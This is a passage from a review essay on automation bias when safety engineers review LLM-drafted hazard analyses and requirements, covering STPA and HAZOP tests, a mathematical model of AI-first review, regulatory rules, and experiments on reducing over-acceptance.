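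A rival view is that relying on an LLM is more like trusting a person's advice. *Human Learning about AI* offers some support, since people over-adopted an AI less when the researchers made it seem less human. The experiment in which identical wrong advice misled physicians about equally under an "AI" label and a "human expert" label also offers some support. The comparison is limited because a human adviser usually has a reputation in one field and something to lose by being wrong.

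Researchers could test whether automation bias in reviewers comes mainly from how they divide their attention or from social trust in the LLM. They could give reviewers the same draft and separately vary whether the reviewer has a second task and whether the LLM discusses the draft or only displays it. The second task should have the larger effect if attention is the main cause, and the conversation should if social trust is. Both could matter, in which case neither the cockpit literature nor research on human advice would be enough to explain the bias on its own.

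Other researchers object that people often rely on algorithms too little. Parasuraman and Riley described "disuse" of automation as well as misuse, and *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause disuse. Vardi and Sedoc cite Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) on algorithm aversion, the tendency to under-rely on algorithms after seeing them err, but they also cite Logg and colleagues (2019), who found that people can give algorithmic advice more weight than human advice. Some LLM results also suggest under-use. Physicians with GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 alone, and people bid less for a diagram tool than its success rate seemed to justify.

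Aversion and over-acceptance can coexist because deciding whether to use a tool is different from deciding how carefully to check it. One team might ban an LLM after a single ridiculous requirement, while another adopts it and gradually stops reading the drafts. Aversion also depends on seeing the algorithm fail. Forecasters soon see when a prediction was wrong, but errors in specifications can stay hidden for years, so aversion probably protects requirements teams less than forecasters.

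Dell'Acqua raises the possibility that underestimating an AI has a useful side effect, as it would if it kept people making an effort. But an engineer who dismisses a draft because a machine wrote it also discards the hazards the draft got right, and a patient can die from one of those hazards.

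## Safety engineering: output tests, a mathematical model, early practice and rules

Engineers use hazard analysis to find dangers that nobody has written down, such as the overdose from repeated boluses. The work is slow, and some engineers now ask an LLM for a first draft. Researchers have tested many of these drafts but have rarely tested the engineers who review them.

### Two methods of hazard analysis

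System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers accidents that can happen even when every component works as designed. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, describe its four steps. For the infusion pump, they might go like this:

1. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is a patient's death, and the hazard is too much of the drug in the patient's body.
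2. The analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of commands and feedback. The nurse programs the pump's controller, the patient asks it for boluses, and the controller runs the motor.
3. The analyst looks for unsafe control actions by asking four questions about each command. Could it be dangerous not to give it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to continue it for too long or too short a time? Giving a bolus is dangerous if the patient has already had the safe maximum for that hour.
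4. The analyst works out how each unsafe action could come about. The controller might, for example, lose its record of earlier boluses when somebody changes the battery.

The third step requires the analyst to say when a bolus would be dangerous, which leads to the hazard missing from the user stories. It also creates a lot of work. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 commands could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that explain them.

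A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from a finished design, usually of a chemical plant. A team goes through the design part by part, combining guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure to identify possible deviations. For each deviation, it records causes, consequences, safeguards and recommendations in a worksheet. For the pump, the team would consider "more flow" by asking what could make the drug run too fast and what would stop it.

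According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), traditional methods work well for hardware failures and deviations in physical quantities, but less well for software and human interaction. The bolus hazard involves both, since a patient keeps pressing a button and the software keeps accepting the requests.

### Tests of LLM-drafted hazard analyses

An LLM can produce a HAZOP worksheet that closely resembles an expert's but is mostly wrong. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four LLMs, including GPT-4o and a version of Gemini, the same plant diagram. All four scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid, possibly because a row that pairs a real cause with the wrong consequence shares most of its wording with a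 correct row. A reviewer skimming the worksheet could easily miss such a row.

Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even at the highest validity rate in the study, about 22 of those would be invalid. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a newer workflow that generates about 200 rows in 20 minutes. Liang and Sin hope it will free engineers to concentrate on review, which would take ten hours at three minutes a row. They had no industrial reference to score the rows against, so the share of valid rows is unknown.

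Results for STPA are similar. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 generated needed expert correction. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) concluded that ChatGPT might be inadequate for STPA without human intervention. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini failed to use systems thinking and did not follow up on their own earlier answers. The second failure matters because each step of STPA builds on the one before.

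Some errors concern the method itself. In *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a set of workshop slides, the presenter gave ChatGPT the STPA handbook and asked for the hazards of a telecommunications satellite. ChatGPT listed items such as a malfunction of the thermal control system, and none of its hazards met the handbook's rules. In STPA, a hazard is a dangerous state of the whole system, and a broken component is only one possible cause. An engineer who accepted the list would be looking for component failures, the approach STPA was meant to improve on.

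A draft with many errors can still be useful as a source of ideas. Diemert and Weber (2023) had an analyst ask ChatGPT for possible causes of hazards in three versions of a simple system. Siddique reports that 64% of ChatGPT's responses contained useful information, while Raeisdanaei and colleagues report that fewer than half were correct. Both figures could be right, since a partly wrong answer can remind an engineer of a real problem.

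The largest recent test concerns cars. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily people can avoid the harm). A table converts the three ratings into a safety level from A to D, or into "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared analyses by nine LLMs, including GPT-5.5, with those of certified engineers, using 1,000 test cases from a set of 3,000, all involving a car that drives forward when it should not.

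The best LLM achieved an F1 score of 0.261 out of 1 for the safety level, with rare and common levels weighted equally. A few simple rules, such as assigning the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, scored 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of LLM and prompt.

Of the cases that the engineers had rated A, B or C, the LLMs wrongly rated 14.9% as QM, and this rose to 41.0% when they were asked to write out their reasoning. Overall accuracy still rose for most of the LLMs, partly because QM is a common answer in these data. A company that chose its prompt by accuracy alone could therefore choose the one that more often removes a necessary safety requirement.

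Wu and colleagues' scores only partly support their conclusion that LLMs often produce plausible hazard narratives. The LLMs were nearly perfect at naming the people at risk, but the best score for the chain of events leading to the hazard was 0.20 out of 1. Flaws in the test may partly explain this low score. In one published example, the engineers' answer mentions a downhill road that does not appear in the scenario as printed, so the LLM may have lost marks for omitting a detail it was not given.

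### Safety engineers as reviewers

These tests measure only the draft. If half of a draft's unsafe control actions are wrong, the finished analysis could contain nearly all of those errors or none, depending on the reviewer.

*Prototype of a Generative AI-Based Analogy Application for Human Error Case Analysis* (Fujiwara, Banno and Okada, 2026) comes closer to studying reviewers. Six safety practitioners from railways, manufacturing and medicine evaluated ChatGPT-5.2's analyses of 121 industrial accidents. The human analyst revised, added to or rejected a median of 68% of the output with a plain prompt and 43% with a structured one.

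The practitioners evidently did not accept the drafts without scrutiny. But the researchers planted no errors, so the fall from 68% to 43% could mean that the structured drafts were better, that people examined them less closely, or both. Fujiwara and colleagues had decided beforehand that a rate between 30% and 60% was desirable, but such a target makes little sense unless we know how much of the draft needed changing.

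It is hard to find a published experiment in which researchers plant errors in an LLM's hazard analysis and count how many safety engineers accept them. Siddique calls for controlled studies of safety engineers. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, writes that direct evidence on AI-assisted nuclear regulatory review "remains limited", and draws mainly on evidence from medicine, aviation and the military. Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, consider the risks that engineers will rely too much on LLM tools or reject them without good reason. Nobody can say which is more common without an experiment.

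Recruitment may be one obstacle, because pump engineers are much harder to find in sufficient numbers than undergraduates. Suppose 60% of safety engineers working alone would notice the bolus hazard, but only 30% of those reviewing a draft that omits it. Researchers would need about 42 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level.

### A model of AI-first review

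Siddique offers a mathematical model in place of the missing data. It predicts Q, the share of a system's safety issues that the final analysis contains, when one engineer reviews an LLM's draft:

Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × a × g × q_h

Here *q_AI* is the share of issues the LLM finds, and *q_h* is the share the engineer would find alone with enough time. The engineer keeps everything the LLM found and also finds some of the issues it missed. How many of the missed issues the engineer finds depends on *a*, the share of independent ability the engineer retains after seeing the draft, and *g*, the share of the normal time the employer still allows.

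Siddique calculates *a* by multiplying three assumed effects. The draft narrows the engineer's view of what could go wrong to 80% of the possibilities. Checking the draft takes 70% of the effort, which leaves 30% for finding new issues. The engineer then keeps only 70% of the new issues and drops the rest, doubting them because the LLM did not mention them. Multiplying 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.168.

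In Siddique's example, the engineer would find 85% of issues alone, the LLM finds 65%, and management cuts the time by 40%:

Q = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.68

Out of 100 issues, the LLM finds 65 and the engineer reviewing its output adds three, for a total of 68. The same engineer working alone would have found 85.

### Problems with the model

Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured the values of a and g in safety work. He describes the values he uses as illustrative and consistent with research on automation bias, including the review by Parasuraman and Manzey. That research supports the idea that people search less when they have an aid, but it does not supply the figure of 0.168.

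The conclusion does not depend on that exact figure. With the same q_AI and q_h, AI-first review matches the engineer working alone only if a × g is at least 0.67, and Siddique's values give 0.10. AI-first review would therefore do worse even if the reviewer kept half their ability and had all the usual time, provided the rest of the model is right.

The assumption about effort lowers the predicted Q from 0.89 to 0.72, more than the other three effects combined. In the model, 30% of the effort yields 30% of the discoveries, but engineers probably find the obvious hazards first. If 30% of the effort yielded 60% of the discoveries, Q would be 0.71 instead of 0.68, still well below 0.85.

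Siddique also makes an arithmetical error that could affect practice. He states that an LLM must find at least 74% of issues for AI-first review to match the engineer alone. His own formula for this threshold is:

q_AI = q_h(1 − a × g) / (1 − a × g × q_h)

With his values, it gives a threshold of 0.84. He suggests that safety assessors ask whether an LLM meets this threshold. An assessor who used 0.74 instead would approve a workflow that, according to the mathematical model, finds 76% of issues when the engineer alone would find 85%.

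Siddique's comparison between workflows is also uneven. The 0.88 for a workflow in which people and the LLM analyse the system separately and then combine their results assumes three analysts, while the 0.68 for AI-first review assumes one. Three AI-first reviewers would reach 0.73, and one analyst working separately from the LLM would reach 0.84.

In the workflow with three separate analysts, the LLM contributes almost nothing. Removing it from the formula lowers Q only from 0.879 to 0.878, because three people already find nearly everything except the issues that everyone overlooks. The mathematical model is therefore a stronger argument for hiring two more analysts than for using the LLM in this way.

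Time makes the largest difference, and Siddique cuts it by 40% only for AI-first review, not for the engineer working alone or the other workflows. The table shows the results of his formulas when all of them have equal time. In the human-first version, one engineer completes an analysis and then asks the LLM for anything missing.

| Workflow | Q with full time | Q with 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
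| One engineer alone | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| AI-first, one reviewer | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| AI-first, three reviewers | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Human-first, one engineer | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Separate analyses, one engineer and the LLM | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Separate analyses, three engineers and the LLM | 0.88 | 0.85 |

With full time, human-first work beats AI-first work by 20 percentage points. With 60% of the time, the two are about equal, and both are much better than an engineer working alone. An employer who switched to human-first work but also cut the schedule would lose that advantage. Siddique warns that managers will be tempted to shorten schedules once they see an LLM finish a draft in minutes. The table suggests that this warning deserves more attention than the choice of workflow.

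Two further assumptions favour AI-first review. The first is that wrong findings carry no penalty, because Q counts only the real issues in the final analysis. But if most of a 200-row worksheet is invalid, the reviewer has to spend hours removing bad rows, and any that remain can lead to useless or harmful requirements.

The second is that the reviewer never deletes a correct finding. The undergraduates who reviewed domain models deleted 15% of the correct classes. If a safety engineer deleted the same share of the LLM's correct findings and nobody restored them, Q would fall from 0.68 to 0.58.

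The model also assumes that the engineer is as likely to find an issue the LLM missed as any other issue. Physicians and LLMs tended to fail on the same cases. If engineers and LLMs also tend to miss the same hazards, combining them will help less than the formulas predict. An experiment could measure the overlap by having engineers and an LLM analyse the same pump separately and comparing what each missed.

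### Early uses in safety work

Developers of hazard-analysis tools often describe them as led by the engineer. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* presents one example, AS-PHALT. An engineer writes a short description of the system, and the tool derives requirements from it. The engineer corrects these requirements before the tool proposes any hazards. The engineer then removes duplicate and irrelevant hazards, and the tool helps to rate the rest.

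Checking the description first should prevent some errors from spreading. But the engineer still sees the LLM's list of hazards before making their own, so the search for hazards is AI-first. The last stage also involves the kind of rating that LLMs did badly in Wu and colleagues' test. LASAR, a tool from Fraunhofer IESE, similarly provides preliminary risk assessments that engineers review, modify or approve.

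Software can make sure nobody skips a question. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, 2026) built an STPA tool that creates a blank entry for every combination of a command and one of the four questions. The LLM must describe an unsafe action or explain why the question does not apply. The tool also checks the text for faults such as vague wording and unverified standards, and won't produce a PDF for distribution until someone fixes the errors or records a reason for overriding the check.

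This guarantees an entry for every command in the control structure, but the LLM also produces the control structure. If it leaves out the patient's request button, the tool creates no blanks for it, and the report can still pass every check. It makes sense for an engineer reviewing such a report to start with the control structure, because one omission there can leave a whole family of hazards out of the report.

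The best-documented use of a language model in a safety institution comes from Idaho National Laboratory. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to draft the overview chapter of a safety analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. The US Department of Energy requires such analyses for its own facilities. They are separate from the licence applications that commercial reactor developers submit to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

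Nuclear safety analysts found that the draft included systems from other types of reactor, such as control by boric acid. It also gave a power of 600 megawatts, although the test facility can host reactors of at most 20 megawatts. Leftover instructions and parts of conversations between the AI agents that wrote the draft remained in the text. The analysts still estimated that starting from the draft could save about half the time needed to write the document.

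Sinha Roy and colleagues later call that saving "demonstrated", but nobody timed the work, and the estimate came from people who had reviewed only one chapter. Nobody planted errors either, so the number the analysts missed is unknown. The laboratory plans to use the tool for safety documents on LOTUS, a real reactor test bed.

It also says a newer LLM should need less correction. If the newer LLM stops leaving its instructions in the text but still sometimes uses a figure from the wrong reactor, reviewers will lose an obvious sign that the draft needs checking.

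Aviation regulators have also shown interest in generating documents automatically. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) quote a US Federal Aviation Administration roadmap stating that software can also generate the documents that support certification. They set out to discover "whether there was any science behind the buzz".

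An error in a regulation can spread further than an error in one manufacturer's documents, because every company that follows the rule may copy it. ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft rules. According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues, "We want good enough." The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals.

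The notes describe what officials intended and do not show that an LLM has written a safety rule now in force. US agencies normally publish proposed rules for comment, which gives outsiders a chance to catch mistakes. But *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) reports that agencies are developing AI tools to sort and categorise those comments. An engineer's warning about a wrong pressure limit would then have to pass through a second AI system before an official read it.

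### What the rules ask of a reviewer

Safety standards have long included rules for software tools that could introduce errors. Under Part 8 of ISO 26262, a manufacturer considers whether a tool's malfunction could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how confident it is that its process would prevent or catch the error. If its confidence is high, the manufacturer does not have to show, for example through testing, that the tool is fit for its purpose, a step called qualification.

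A company could therefore argue that its LLM needs no qualification because an engineer reviews every line. This argument depends on how good the review is. Reviewers who let two-thirds of wrong elements through, as the undergraduates did, would not justify high confidence. Safety engineers may be much better, and a company could test this by planting errors for them to find. If its reviewers caught all of 29 planted errors, it could be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of errors of that kind.

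Aviation has a similar rule. DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, calls for qualifying a tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a required process if nobody verifies its output as the guidance specifies. DO-330 explains how to qualify the tool. Human verification can again replace qualification, so a weak review leaves the output of an unqualified tool poorly checked.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, divides support tools into three classes according to how they could affect the final code. The least demanding class, T1, is for tools whose output can't contribute to the code even indirectly, such as text editors and requirements tools that do not generate code. On a literal reading, an LLM that drafts requirements might belong in T1. However, an assessor could reasonably put it in T3, the class that includes compilers, because unlike a text editor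 it can propose a requirement, such as a dose limit, that a programmer then builds into a pump.

ISO 26262 also requires someone independent of the authors to review the hazard analysis. This independence is organisational and concerns matters such as who manages the reviewer. Two engineers from different departments can meet the requirement even if both work from the same LLM's list of hazards. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it appears.

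Siddique objects to tool qualification mainly because it treats output as either correct or incorrect. A plausible hazard list that omits repeated boluses may contain no false statement, and the tool has not malfunctioned in the usual sense. He makes the same criticism of Annex C of ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, a draft specification that covers AI-based software tools. As he describes it, the draft addresses whether people can catch wrong output, but not whether seeing the output first makes them worse at finding what is missing. It was still a committee draft in 2026, so it may change.

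Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on that output automatically, which the Act calls automation bias.

Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, and systems for listed uses, such as safety components in critical infrastructure. An AI system that controls a pump's dose could qualify. Mistakes by an LLM that helps an engineer write the pump's requirements could affect every pump the manufacturer sells, but the LLM probably would not qualify, because it is not part of the pump and drafting specifications is not a listed use.

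Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 was to apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively. Manufacturers therefore need to check the current amended text for the date that applies to them.

People who know about automation bias may still miss what a draft leaves out, since in Skitka's second experiment, teaching students about omission errors did not reduce those errors.

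Regulators who use AI to review a manufacturer's evidence face the same difficulty. Stein notes that the NRC's human factors guidance covers how the regulator evaluates the people and automation at the plants it oversees, but not how its own staff should use AI. He recommends that, for conclusions that matter to safety, a qualified reviewer form an initial assessment before seeing the AI's output.

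## Experiments on reducing over-acceptance

Stein's advice to form an initial assessment before seeing the AI's output is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. Medicine and aviation have long used such steps, for example in checklists and in the rule that a doctor must consider an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. Experiments give some support to forcing functions, but these prevent only some over-acceptance and may also make people reject good advice.

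### Deciding before seeing the answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three forcing designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They analysed the choices of 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals. In one forcing design, workers chose first and could revise their choice after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. Workers in the comparison conditions either saw a suggestion and an explanation immediately or had no AI.

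| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people 16 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong suggestion. It recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions, and people without AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong.

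Forcing did not improve accuracy over all the meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, workers chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 67% of the time with forcing. This estimate is rough, and Buçinca and colleagues did not test the difference. If the difference is real, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the suggestion is wrong and lowers it by about five when the suggestion is right, so it would improve overall accuracy only if more than about one suggestion in five was wrong. A team specifying a pump's dose limits could still accept that loss to avoid more of the AI's errors.

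Buçinca and colleagues also report that the workers gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. If a company makes the extra step optional, the reviewers who most need it may be the most likely to skip it.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. Deciding first could still have an advantage in specification work that the experiment could not detect, because every ingredient was visible in the picture of the meal. An analyst who lists hazards before opening a draft might write down repeated boluses and would then have a list to compare with the draft, which an analyst who only waits would not.

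There is less evidence from experiments with LLMs. People who ranked requirements before seeing an LLM's ranking mostly kept their own, and the Florence students who began with ChatGPT seemed to gain less from practice. Neither result shows that deciding first helps people catch an LLM's errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also cites work by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which learners had to explain their reasoning step by step before receiving AI-written code. This kept them engaged and discouraged passive copying.

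Prompting people to think after they see the draft looks less promising. In an experiment from the same paper, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts by GPT-4o for tasks such as analysing product reviews. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

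None of the prompts significantly reduced over-reliance compared with the control group, though people who answered the question about assumptions over-relied less than those who answered the "what if" question. However, the paper's adjusted analysis exactly reverses the groups' order on accuracy from the raw results. It also makes the tasks with errors look easier than the tasks without them, when the raw results show the opposite. The adjusted analysis may have counted inaccurate answers as accurate. Based on the published results, a team has little reason to adopt either question. Participants rated the combination of both questions most helpful, but it did not make them significantly more accurate than any other group.

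### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation should help most when it makes an answer easy to check. A line drawn through a maze, for example, shows at a glance whether the route hits a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* that people choose whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. They tested this with mazes and found that over-reliance depended on the difficulty of the task and the explanation, and on the money at stake.

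Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared explanations on a harder task in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each. One group worked without an LLM, and the other three received GPT-4's output in different formats. The last column of the table covers cases in which both the diagnosis and any explanation were wrong.

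| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no LLM | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, with short justifications | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 80.0% (first choice) |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the LLM's errors. The last column does not support that explanation, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost none.

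Part of the gain probably came from better diagnoses by GPT-4, which was right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. They note that this restriction also excludes cases where the LLM's help made the most difference. A separate analysis that adjusted for whether the LLM was right still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning may therefore have helped radiologists accept right answers, even if it did not help them reject wrong ones.

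Radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses followed the LLM's wrong first choice more often than those who saw the other formats, even though seeing alternatives might be expected to reduce anchoring. The formats failed on different cases, so some wrong diagnoses may have been more believable than others. The result still gives teams a reason to test a list of alternatives before relying on it as a safeguard.

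Step-by-step reasoning also takes longer to read, at about 189 words per case compared with 63 for the shortest format. A shorter explanation could help the reader of a specification more. A tool could annotate the class Flow Rate with the user story it came from and the rule about attributes. It could annotate the faulty bolus formula with a run with three boluses that the formula allows. Neither annotation would alert the reader to a hazard missing from the draft.

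### Stated uncertainty and visible sources

In one experiment, 404 people answered medical questions with or without a fictional search engine built on an LLM. When the search engine used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in it and agreed with its answers less often. Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers and concluded that first-person expressions of uncertainty reduce over-reliance, as do explanations designed to help users check the output and an AI's critiques of its own output.

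Lower agreement is useful only if the answers people reject are mostly wrong. Suppose a draft has 60 requirements, six of them wrong, and an engineer has time to check ten thoroughly. Choosing ten at random would find one error on average. If the LLM marks ten as uncertain and four of those are wrong, the engineer could find four. If the marks are unrelated to the errors, checking the marked requirements would still find only one on average, and the engineer may trust the 50 unmarked requirements too much.

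An LLM's stated confidence therefore has to track its accuracy, unlike the 100% that GPT-4 usually gave for its classes in domain models. *What large language models know and what people think they know* reports that people were better at judging an LLM's accuracy when its wording matched its internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Showing a percentage alone may have little effect. In *To Trust or to Think*, people who saw how confident the AI was in its uncertain suggestions did not perform significantly differently from those who saw only the explanation.

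Sources let readers check an LLM's answer against something outside it. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the LLM provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). For a pump, a tool could link each dose limit to the relevant line of the prescribing information, though the analyst would still have to open the link.

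### Practice on planted failures

Trainees are more likely to learn from an aid's failures if somebody points them out. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, starting with three wrong emissions figures made no difference to the workers, perhaps because a worker who doesn't notice a wrong figure has no reason to become suspicious.

Feedback seems to reduce over-acceptance. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people discounted a misleading LLM only when they learned the right answers. Feedback also made them more willing to follow an accurate LLM, so it improved their judgement rather than just making them distrustful. But each LLM was either always right or always wrong, whereas a trainee who practises on realistic drafts has the harder task of learning which parts to doubt.

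Parasuraman and Manzey's review describes a process-control experiment in which trainees who had experienced an aid's wrong diagnoses during practice checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though this did not completely prevent them from following a wrong one.

The timing of the failures may matter too. Beck and colleagues cite work by Nourani and others in which people relied more on a system and made more errors when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. A training course could therefore begin with drafts that contain planted errors and reveal those errors after each draft. To find out whether the course worked, trainers would need to test people on new drafts with both missing hazards and wrong requirements, and compare them with colleagues who had not taken the course.

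### Accountability and a second reviewer

Holding people accountable for their decisions has had mixed results. In the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots they would be held accountable did not significantly reduce errors. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

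If that result carries over, a company should hold its engineers accountable for the errors they let through, because being accountable for the delivery date gives them a reason to check less. Paying people for accuracy may not have the same effect as making them justify their decisions. The accuracy bonus that Beck and colleagues offered did not help, and they describe earlier research on performance pay for similar work as mixed.

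Adding a second reviewer may not reduce over-acceptance. Skitka's student pairs did no better than students working alone, and Mosier's group later found that automation bias persisted in professional crews. Neither training about the bias nor prompts to verify helped those crews. Crew members share the same displays, so one misleading message can reach both of them.

Sharing a draft causes a similar problem. Beck and colleagues point out that when several people label data after seeing the same suggestions, their agreement can overstate the quality of their labels. They also cite research showing that errors made with such suggestions are more systematic than errors people make on their own.

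Two reviewers can also miss the same errors because some errors are hard for everyone. If each reviewer catches 40% of errors and every error is equally hard to find, two working independently catch 64%. Now suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 70% chance of catching an easy one and a 10% chance of catching a hard one. Each reviewer still catches 40% on average, but together they catch only 55% of all errors and 19% of the hard ones. A second reviewer who starts from the pump's hazards would probably add more than one who rereads the draft.

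### Remedies tried in modelling tools

The developers of MAGDA, the tool that suggests classes for a domain model, found that people accepted the smallest share of suggestions when the suggestions came only after they had finished the model. This is a form of human-first work. *How Can AI Capture Domain Knowledge for Modeling*, a keynote talk by one of the developers (Sahraoui, 2026), recommends this timing for people who prefer to think alone but warns that the suggestions may come too late.

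The low acceptance rate at the end is ambiguous. Participants may have already included the useful classes, or they may have been reluctant to change a finished model. Such reluctance would be a problem if the LLM suggested a class that the analyst had overlooked, such as Bolus History. Ben Chaaben and colleagues measured uptake and preference, not error detection.

Participants did not prefer human-first work either. In a final task, they could choose any mode and switch freely. Of the 30 participants, 22 turned on automatic suggestions first, usually after building part of the model themselves. Seventeen later switched from automatic suggestions to requesting them, and nobody switched back. Only a third used the end-of-task mode, although participants had rated its suggestions as useful.

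Another approach is for the tool to ask questions about its own draft. *Towards Human-in-the-Loop LLM-Enabled Domain Modeling* (Silva, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which an LLM drafts a model, then a program with fixed rules asks a person about the most uncertain parts. The method estimates the LLM's confidence in each element, looks for common modelling patterns that suggest a question, and updates the model after each answer. The default settings in the tool's public code repository (BESSER-PEARL) allow at most ten questions and set a confidence threshold of 0.8 for asking them.

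For the pump, the tool might generate the question "Can a flow rate exist without a prescription?" The user has to make a decision to answer it, but could accept a box in a finished diagram without making one. However, if the LLM assigned 95% confidence to Flow Rate being a class, the tool would not generate the question. The tool also has no confidence score for a class that the draft omits, so it would generate a question about the missing bolus history only if one of its patterns happened to trigger one.

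The software can also simulate the expert who answers the questions. This can test whether good answers improve the model, but not whether a novice would give good answers or agree with the draft. Testing that would require an experiment in which people answered questions about drafts with known errors.

In ModeLLer, a tool for novice modellers, users build diagrams themselves by joining blocks on the screen. They can ask an LLM for ideas, and another feature uses an LLM to describe the current diagram in plain language. In *Designing Adaptive AI Assistance for Block-Based Modelling*, Mannari, Turchi and colleagues tested the tool with eight participants, mostly agronomists, who modelled the use of drones to monitor crops. When participants got stuck, a hidden researcher sent hints that appeared to come from the software.

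Participants followed nearly 80% of the 34 hints, but only half of all the hints led to the intended result. This high uptake is not a sign of over-reliance, because a person wrote the hints and most concerned practical matters such as how to connect two blocks. The researchers measured how people used the tool and what they thought of it, but did not check whether the finished models were correct and had no comparison group.

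The plain-language description, the most popular feature, sometimes mentioned interactions that were not in the diagram. One participant judged the model by this text and felt reassured because "what I had in mind was written there". Even an analyst who draws every class could therefore over-rely on an LLM's explanation of the diagram.

### Estimating how many errors remain

A specification team does not have to wait for better experiments to find out how well its own reviewers check. It can plant errors in a draft, a technique called error seeding:

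1. An engineer who will not review the draft inserts ten errors and keeps a list of them.
2. The reviewers check the draft with their usual tools and in their usual time, marking everything they would change.
3. The engineer sorts their marks into planted errors, real errors and false alarms.
4. The team divides the number of real errors found by the share of planted errors found. The result estimates how many real errors the draft contained.
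5. The engineer removes any planted errors that the reviewers missed and checks the list again before anyone uses the specification.

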